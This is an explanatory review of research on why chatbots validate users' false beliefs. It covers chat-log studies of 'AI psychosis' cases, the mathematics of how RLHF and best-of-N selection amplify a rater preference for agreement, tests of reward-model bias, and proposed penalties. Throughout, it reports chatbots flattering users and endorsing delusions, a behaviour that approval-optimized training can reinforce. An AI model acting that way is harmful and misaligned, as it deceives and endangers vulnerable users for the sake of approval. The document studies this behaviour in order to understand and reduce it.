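# Approval-Optimized Training as an Explanation for Chatbots Validating False Beliefs

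## What the chatbots did and how they are trained

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on a vast amount of human writing to generate text. Chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong. Usually this matters little, but since 2025 journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers have collected cases in which a chatbot agreed for weeks that its user had, for example, discovered a new branch of mathematics or awakened a conscious being inside the software. The press calls these episodes "AI psychosis". A common explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on how much people like their answers, which rewards telling people what they like to hear.

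Chatbots validate false beliefs even though they can explain why they shouldn't, which makes the behavior puzzling. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT and Claude will readily say they should not push anyone toward psychosis and can describe how to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a sign that training produces drives nobody asked for. Their most telling case is Allan Brooks, whose transcripts of more than a million words Steven Adler examined in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). For nearly a month, ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. Brooks got out partly by describing what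 had happened to a different chatbot, which did not have the earlier conversation as context and quickly identified the claims as baseless. New York Times reporters then tested the second chatbot and found that it could slide into the same behavior.

So a model can give the right answer in one setting but not in another, and the length of the conversation seems to matter. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), which compares how models respond to delusional beliefs, reports that short tests understate the danger of some systems and miss that others get safer as the conversation goes on.

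### Sycophancy and false validation

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the user's interests warrant correction. False validation is sycophancy in which the model endorses a user's false belief.

Suppose a user is excited about having invented a faster-than-light engine. If the user remarks that sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, a chatbot that agrees is simply correct. If the chatbot replies that the excitement makes sense after so many nights of work, it acknowledges a feeling without endorsing the engine. Only a reply that the engine would work is false validation. Chatbots can acknowledge a feeling without validating a false belief. In a test conversation that *AI Psychosis* (2026) reproduces, GPT-5, under instructions written for this purpose, told a user preoccupied with an imagined other life that the image might well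 feel appealing, then suggested treating it as just one idea the mind kept returning to.

Sycophantic agreement can be defined exactly when a question has a definite answer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) write $c$ for the user's claim, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the truth. Agreement is sycophantic when $y = c$ but $c \neq y^*$, as when the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion, to exclude errors the model repeats because it doesn't know the answer.

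They also examined the internal activity of several openly available models. For each behavior, they calculated the average difference in activity between answers that showed the behavior and answers that did not, then added that difference while the model was running. Adding the difference for sycophantic agreement made that behavior more frequent and left praise and correct agreement largely unchanged. Training a chatbot not to flatter may therefore not stop it from validating false beliefs. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones also looked nearly identical in the early stages of the model's processing but clearly different in the later ones, even though the wording of the answers could be the same. The model's internal activity can therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement even when its answers do not. This fits the puzzle well, though most of these tests used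 sums and simple facts rather than a month of conversation about cosmic destiny.

Other researchers define sycophancy more broadly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user that invites alignment, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgment or proper correction. The user need not be factually wrong. Experts disagree about whether many behaviors are sycophantic, although *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a finding that unwarranted praise is among those they recognize most consistently. These differences affect how many responses are counted as sycophantic.

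### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, provides the most detailed record of the behavior. It examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the 19 answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Where the logs recorded the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages and GPT-5 for most of the rest, so the study describes chatbots that newer ones have since surpassed.

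One user believed they had supernatural powers and a method of faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another was given a mistaken explanation of physics by the chatbot and came to believe they could see into the future. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. A third brought articles and acquaintances' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress."

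To count such behavior, the researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. They checked the results against their own judgment on 560 messages, with three people rating each. The model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa score, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.566, not far below the 0.613 among the human raters. Most of its errors were false positives. The human majority rejected 116 of the 299 code matches it reported in this sample, while it missed only 8 matches that the majority found.

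The main result is that markers of sycophancy appear in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, according to the introduction, or "more than 70%", according to the chart's caption. Either number is best read as a measure of general agreeableness, because the sycophancy codes include things a good listener would do. One is summarizing what the user has just said, which occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Another is positive affirmation, at about 65%, which includes emotional reassurance even without praise.

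Another often-quoted figure is that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. This is one of the codes the automated reader applied poorly. Human raters rejected its flags on 9 of 13 test messages. If that ratio held across the logs, the true share would be around 12%, but 13 messages are far too few to establish this, and the raters often disagreed with one another on this code.

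The code closest to false validation covers messages in which the chatbot endorses, apparently in earnest, something impossible or wildly implausible. It was applied to 59,822 messages, about 29% of the chatbots' total. In a check of 20 test messages, raters rejected 3 of the 12 that the model had flagged and found 2 that it had missed among the other 8. Users endorsed delusions in about 15% of their own messages. Part of that gap may come from chatbots writing longer messages, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users supplied all the delusions and chatbots only occasionally agreed.

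The study can't show how often this happens to chatbot users in general. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also did not code a comparison set of ordinary conversations, so the study can't show how far 80%, or 29%, exceeds the normal rate. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, but that count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many users it was drawn from. Clinical evidence is only starting to appear. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical center in which 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.

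Causation is even harder to establish, because the clean test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that feeds delusions, and no ethics board would allow that. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead used logs from 19 people and found that a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own history. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger but brief. A delusional message from the user sharply raised the odds of one from the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had a half-life of two and a half turns and was the largest influence over whole conversations. These results don't establish causation, because an unmeasured third factor could produce the same pattern.

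In its news report on the research, Stanford University (2026) relays the researchers' view that AI "has been programmed to please and to validate." They may well be right, but these data come from logs of finished chatbots, which can't show how the chatbots were trained.

### Two questions

The approval explanation addresses why chatbots validate false beliefs. How the validation affects users is a separate question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates that effect on a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood. Each round, the user voices an opinion and updates by the laws of probability on the chatbot's reply. With a set probability, the chatbot picks whichever reply most strengthens the opinion just voiced. Within 100 rounds, the user almost never became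 99% sure of the falsehood if the chatbot was impartial, but did so in half of the simulations if it was always sycophantic. Some of the added risk remained even when the chatbot could state only true facts and the user knew it might be sycophantic. The spiral results from repeated exchanges, since the simulated chatbot responds to one message at a time and has no aim of convincing the user of anything.

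### How a chatbot is trained

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains unusually plainly how the company makes and updates the models in ChatGPT. Other developers follow broadly the same steps.

Chatbot training begins with predicting text. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters on an enormous body of writing so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. It can continue any document in the same manner, whether that is a physics textbook or a forum post claiming to refute physics.

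Developers then train the model to imitate good answers. OpenAI uses "a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models." The training computation is the same as before, but the model now learns to predict a helpful assistant's replies.

Examples of ideal answers are expensive, and it is easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. So developers commonly also collect comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and in the usual formulation the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

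$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of people would pick A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. What comes out is an estimate of preference. Truth enters into it only as far as the people comparing the answers noticed the truth and cared about it. (OpenAI does not disclose in its post how it built its own main signal.)

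The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. It notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior.

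The weights given to correctness and to being liked can determine which reply training favors. In a made-up example, a reply that corrects the inventor of the faster-than-light engine scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for being liked, while a reply that validates the engine scores 0 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.7 and being liked 0.3, the correction totals 0.76 and the validation 0.27. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.52 and 0.54, so training pushes toward validation even if nobody decided that false beliefs deserve support. OpenAI believes that a shift in the balance of its signals contributed to an unusually sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

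People's reactions can also matter after training. Before a release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. OpenAI can then choose a version because people like it, even if the training reward didn't depend on anyone's approval.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number used to calculate changes to the model's parameters. The word can misleadingly suggest a treat that the model enjoys and works to get more of. The model does not ordinarily have access to the reward while writing an answer, and training works whether or not anything inside the model represents it. A model that received high rewards for agreeing will tend to agree, much as a plant with no notion of fitness grows toward the light because its ancestors did well by doing so.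 Some models may nonetheless come to represent what their graders reward and pursue it, but showing this would require separate evidence.

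## How selecting for approval increases agreement with false beliefs

The approval explanation consists of four linked claims. People who rate answers favor agreement in some cases where the user is wrong. The reward model, trained on these ratings, scores such agreement higher. Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong one in the chatbot. Finally, the chatbot shows the same bias in conversations that nobody rated, including ones about faster-than-light engines.

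The evidence that people prefer responses matching the user's views is uneven. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people are more likely to prefer such responses, while *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weak preference that varied with who did the rating and what they saw.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model endorse more false beliefs. The derivation assumes unlimited rating data and training that reaches its exact optimum, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

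### How optimization changes the answers

It is easiest to start with a reward that already exists and ask what training does with it. Write $x$ for the prompt, which can include the whole conversation so far, and $y$ for an answer. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the policy before reward training begins, usually that of a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

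$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A larger $\beta$ reduces this penalty, so $\beta$ represents optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model toward highly rewarded answers.

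This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by $Z_\beta(x)$, the average weight of the base policy's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the base policy never gives still has zero probability after training, however high its reward.

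Now let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 if it corrects it. $A$ records agreement and ignores truth, so Shapira and colleagues average it only over prompts in which the user's stance is false. That makes it a measure of false validation. On any one such prompt, training changes the probability of endorsement by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

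Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the answers of the policy in its subscript. The covariance, Cov, is positive when endorsing answers tend to have above-average weights. So false validation increases exactly when, among the answers the model would already have given, the endorsing ones have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. For false validation to increase across a whole set of prompts, the right-hand side must be positive when averaged over those prompts.

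Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as

$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

where $p_1$ is the base policy's probability of endorsing, $p_0 = 1 - p_1$ is its probability of correcting, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the endorsing and correcting answers. The product $p_1 p_0$ is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always corrects. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

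When the pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta\, p_1 p_0\, \Delta$, where the mean reward gap $\Delta$ is the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers. If $\Delta$ is positive, a little training increases false validation.

### Where the reward gap comes from

The reward model learns from comparisons, and only some of them can create a gap. Choosing between two endorsing answers reveals nothing about how endorsement compares with correction. What matters is the mixed pair, one endorsing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$ to the same prompt. Let $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log odds of that preference:

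$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

with $y_1$ and $y_0$ drawn from the base policy's endorsing and correcting answers. An even split gives 0, and a 60% preference for endorsement gives $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. Log odds appear because that is what a difference between two scores means in the usual formula for reward models, known as the Bradley–Terry model. (With a different formula, its inverse takes their place.) If the formula describes people's choices exactly and the reward model has learned them perfectly, $\Delta$ equals $B$.

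Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which $B$ is about 0.316, a tilt toward endorsement, yet the best-fitting rewards have a gap of about −0.066. They also prove that this can't happen if $B$ is greater than $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed-pair choices and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If those probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the preference for endorsement is a uniform 60%, the theorem guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points, though the gap may still be positive when the error is larger.

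### A worked example

Suppose the base policy endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer the endorsing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. For simplicity, let all endorsing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. The reward gap is $\ln 1.5$, so training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{\beta \ln 1.5} = 1.5^\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, this is about 7.6, and the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.9, so the trained model endorses the belief in about 65% of its answers. The table gives results for other made-up numbers.

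| Base policy endorses | Raters prefer endorsement | $\beta$ | Trained policy endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 1 | about 27% |
| 20% | 60% | 5 | about 65% |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | about 94% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 5 | about 0.75% |
| 20% | 40% | 5 | about 3% |

Strong selection for approval turns a modest majority preference among raters into nearly uniform behavior by the model. At $\beta = 10$, the model corrects the user only about 6% of the time, although raters preferred the correction in four pairs out of ten. The last row shows that the same process amplifies a preference for corrections just as well, so training on human ratings does not make false validation inevitable.

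The row for a base rate of 0.1% may help explain why chatbots endorse beliefs they can identify as false. Since $x$ includes the conversation so far, the base rate can differ between a fresh question and the same question after weeks of excited conversation. If it were 0.1% in the fresh conversation and 20% in the long one, the same reward gap would barely change the first answer but greatly change the second. Nobody has measured these rates for a case like Allan Brooks's, so this explanation is consistent with the theory but untested.

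The result can change if endorsing answers earn different rewards. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are such crude flattery that they win only 1% of the time. Raters still prefer endorsement in about 54% of mixed pairs, but the heavy losses pull the average log odds down to about −0.09, so weak pressure makes endorsement slightly rarer. At $\beta = 5$ the crude answers have practically no weight, the others dominate, and endorsement rises from 20% to about 63%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap, and that the direction of the change can reverse as pressure increases. A developer who checks only the average reward could miss this reversal.

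### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can also influence answers without any further training of the chatbot. In best-of-$N$ selection, the chatbot writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. The change in endorsement is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, U_x^{\,N-1}\right)$$

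As $N$ grows, the factor $U_x^{N-1}$ concentrates the weight on the highest-ranked answers, so $N$ has the same role here as $\beta$ in training.

In the simple version of the example, the system returns an endorsing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers endorses the belief. The probability of this is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is about 67% for five answers and 97% for sixteen. Only the ranking matters, so a reward model that scored endorsement slightly higher would produce the same result as one that scored it far higher.

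### What existing reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that put accuracy first and corrected it. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three models.

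On most prompts, the reward was higher for correction. That fits a limited version of the approval explanation, in which training discourages false validation in many cases and encourages it in others. But the two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different verdicts, and a reward model might have scored an encouraging tone higher. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue.

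The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts behavior. They sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt, then applied best-of-$N$ selection to ordinary answers from a different model. As $N$ increased, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less common on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which partly explains the match. But the match was not guaranteed, because the sorting used answers that one model wrote to instructions, while the selection used ordinary answers from another. Across the full set of prompts, the second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

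Those reward models are small and old by current standards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including four newer ones at or near the top of a public ranking. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best reward model then favored the wrong answer on about 24% of these questions, another of the newer ones on 58%, and the oldest on 63%. So a reward model that favors the correct answer can switch to a wrong one because the user suggested it, much as chatbots do.

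The usual checks on rating data may miss the problem. Developers often look for unreliable raters by comparing raters' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when working conditions bias all the raters in the same direction, they still agree with one another, so the comparison doesn't reveal the bias.

### Who judges, what they see and when

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor an answer that endorses a false belief. The answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may share the belief. The second reason should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who wrote the misconception into the prompt also judges the correction. The researchers therefore conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than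 independent rating does.

Developers use two broad kinds of information about what people like. Approval signals measure how much people like an answer, and include annotators' comparisons and users' thumbs-up clicks. Engagement signals measure continued use, such as session length or whether the user comes back.

| | Annotators' comparisons | Users' clicks | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually paid raters with instructions | The user who wrote the prompt | Nobody directly; the developer infers it from use |
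| What they can see | Alternative answers and the conversation so far | Usually one answer, and their own situation | The user sees the whole exchange; the developer sees only whether it continued |
| Over what period | One answer at a time, soon after reading it | Usually moments after the answer | Minutes to weeks |

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used all three in developing its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation and the latest answers, and ranked the answers by how engaging they were. A reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main reward. Meta selected some of the training examples using other models, which predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It then compared deployed versions in seven-day tests of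 engagement. Nie and colleagues gave the annotators' rankings priority because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

However, annotators aren't necessarily independent of the prompt. In one of Meta's two procedures, they chatted with the character themselves and rated its replies as they went. Meta also asked them about engagement, which gave them little reason to check whether a character's claims were true.

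Feedback clicks come from a small and unusual share of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a friendly goodbye. A reward model trained on them sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. The same could plausibly happen to justified corrections. When a person believes they have invented a faster-than-light engine, they are also the only judge of the reply, which is the risky arrangement described in the conjecture.

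Engagement covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Someone may keep writing because they are delighted or lonely, or because the chatbot keeps getting something wrong. By this measure, Brooks's million words would look like a great success. Engagement is also hard to turn into a reward for a single answer. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a response. They chose hearts partly as a substitute for these signals. A ten-point increase in the percentage of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

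Choosing which model version to release based on user engagement resembles best-of-$N$ selection, but among whole models instead of answers. The selection pressure is weaker when there are few candidates. OpenAI made this kind of decision in April 2025, when it released an unusually sycophantic update because users who had tried it responded positively.

When users rate a chatbot matters because a false belief can be pleasant today and harmful in a month. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that takes simulated later consequences into account. Training on immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time but lower ratings in hindsight and less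 real benefit. Delaying the rating doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone whose delusion has deepened over the month may rate the chatbot even more highly at the end.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward gap drives the increase, a developer could cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents an increase on a given prompt:

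$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, the penalty is $\ln 1.5$, equal to the advantage raters gave endorsement. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the base policy does, so it keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings. The penalty brings endorsement back only to the base policy's 20%, because it is meant to stop training from increasing endorsement. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take considerable resources, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. In practice, a developer would therefore use one value for all prompts and prevent an increase only on average.

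The researchers did not test their penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Such a measure is difficult to build because it must detect endorsement, including endorsement conveyed by framing or omission. The penalty also requires some way to know that the user's belief is false. Once the detector is part of the reward, training favors whatever endorsement the detector misses. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that misled users with true facts alone, which shows how hard detection could be.

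Separating bad agreement from good agreement is hard inside reward models as well. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success separating the two in chatbots, so the distinction may exist in a form that removing a single direction can't isolate.

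Another possible remedy is to have AI systems rate answers under written rules, which Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports. But the AI raters may have the same bias as human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favored sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward fitted to an AI's preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the AI had judged the answers by principles that discourage it. Changing that weight to a penalty reduced sycophancy but left some sensitivity to the user's opinion.

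Grading rules can also introduce the bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each of 20 sets of rules and on an opposite version of each. Models trained on the original rules wrongly agreed with users more often than those trained on the opposite versions, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. This growth fits the theory, but the difference was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Rules for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

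### From rated answers to new conversations

The theory doesn't explain the last step, how agreement learned on some prompts spreads to others. Shapira and colleagues treat the answers to each prompt as if training could adjust them separately, so a reward gap on one prompt doesn't affect the answers to another. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes agreement more likely in one conversation can make it more likely in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this on a small scale in the models they trained on grading rules. The training prompts came from two existing collections, and the difference in wrongful agreement also appeared on newly written test messages.

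A model could learn to agree with false beliefs even from entirely sensible ratings. If most users in the data are right, raters will often reward agreement because it is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model might learn from this to associate agreement in general with reward. It would then agree with users who are wrong, even though no rater had ever preferred a false answer. Approval-optimized training would still explain the behavior, but the fault would lie in what the model generalized from the ratings.

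The formulas contain only the probabilities of answers and their rewards. They can show that endorsement becomes more likely, but not what inside the model produces it or which generalization the model has learned. One model might have learned a simple habit of agreeing, while another might work out what each user hopes to hear and answer accordingly. If both gave the same answers with the same probabilities on every training prompt, they would receive the same rewards, and the theory would describe them identically.

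## Whether people rate false validation highly

Optimizing for approval can amplify a preference for correction as readily as a preference for agreement, so the approval explanation depends on evidence that people favor answers that endorse false beliefs. Evidence that they like agreement in general isn't enough, because users are often right.

### Early evidence from comparisons

The explanation owes much of its standing to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was better written, which was more truthful and which agreed more with the beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature received a value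 $\phi_i$ of 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether answer A had more of it, answer B did or neither did. The researchers fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

This is the usual reward-model formula with the difference in scores broken down into named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

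Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of which answer people preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An answer that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

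The regression doesn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. The condition that everything else is equal also rarely holds for false beliefs, because an answer that endorses one usually gains on agreement but loses on truthfulness.

Another experiment in the paper addressed the question more directly. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that endorsed it and one that corrected it and explained why. They made the endorsements unusually convincing by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

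None of these crowdworkers was the user who held the misconception, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, which is a different problem from people enjoying agreement. The quality of the correction also affected ratings, at least those from the reward model used for Claude 2. That model scored the convincing endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, but above an explained correction only 45% of the time even on the hardest misconceptions.

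### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined human ratings directly. They built an automated grader that labels each claim in a user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The grader then sorts the chatbot's answer into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, which gives an agreeability score from 0 to 6. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction.

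This category is broader than false validation. If someone asks for help with a letter to investors about a faster-than-light engine and the chatbot writes it without comment, the grader can count that as inappropriate agreement even though the chatbot never said the engine would work.

To check the grader, three of the researchers labeled 299 exchanges. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). It flagged all 131 cases of inappropriate agreement, and its 24 errors were all false alarms. The three had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so their verdicts are more uniform than independent ones would be. On 99 other examples whose answers five experts had agreed on, the grader was right 92.9% of the time. The false alarms make the absolute rates too high, but they distort a comparison between preferred and rejected answers less if they are equally common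 for both.

The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, designed to study differences in values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

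| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
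| Gap, contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that ratings teach models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. If that were so, raters should usually prefer the more agreeable answer, whatever the claim. But ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, and many of the larger gaps came from valid claims, where the agreeable answer was also correct.

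The approval-training explanation fits some preference datasets better than others. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, including one-sided accounts of absent people, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored disagreement.

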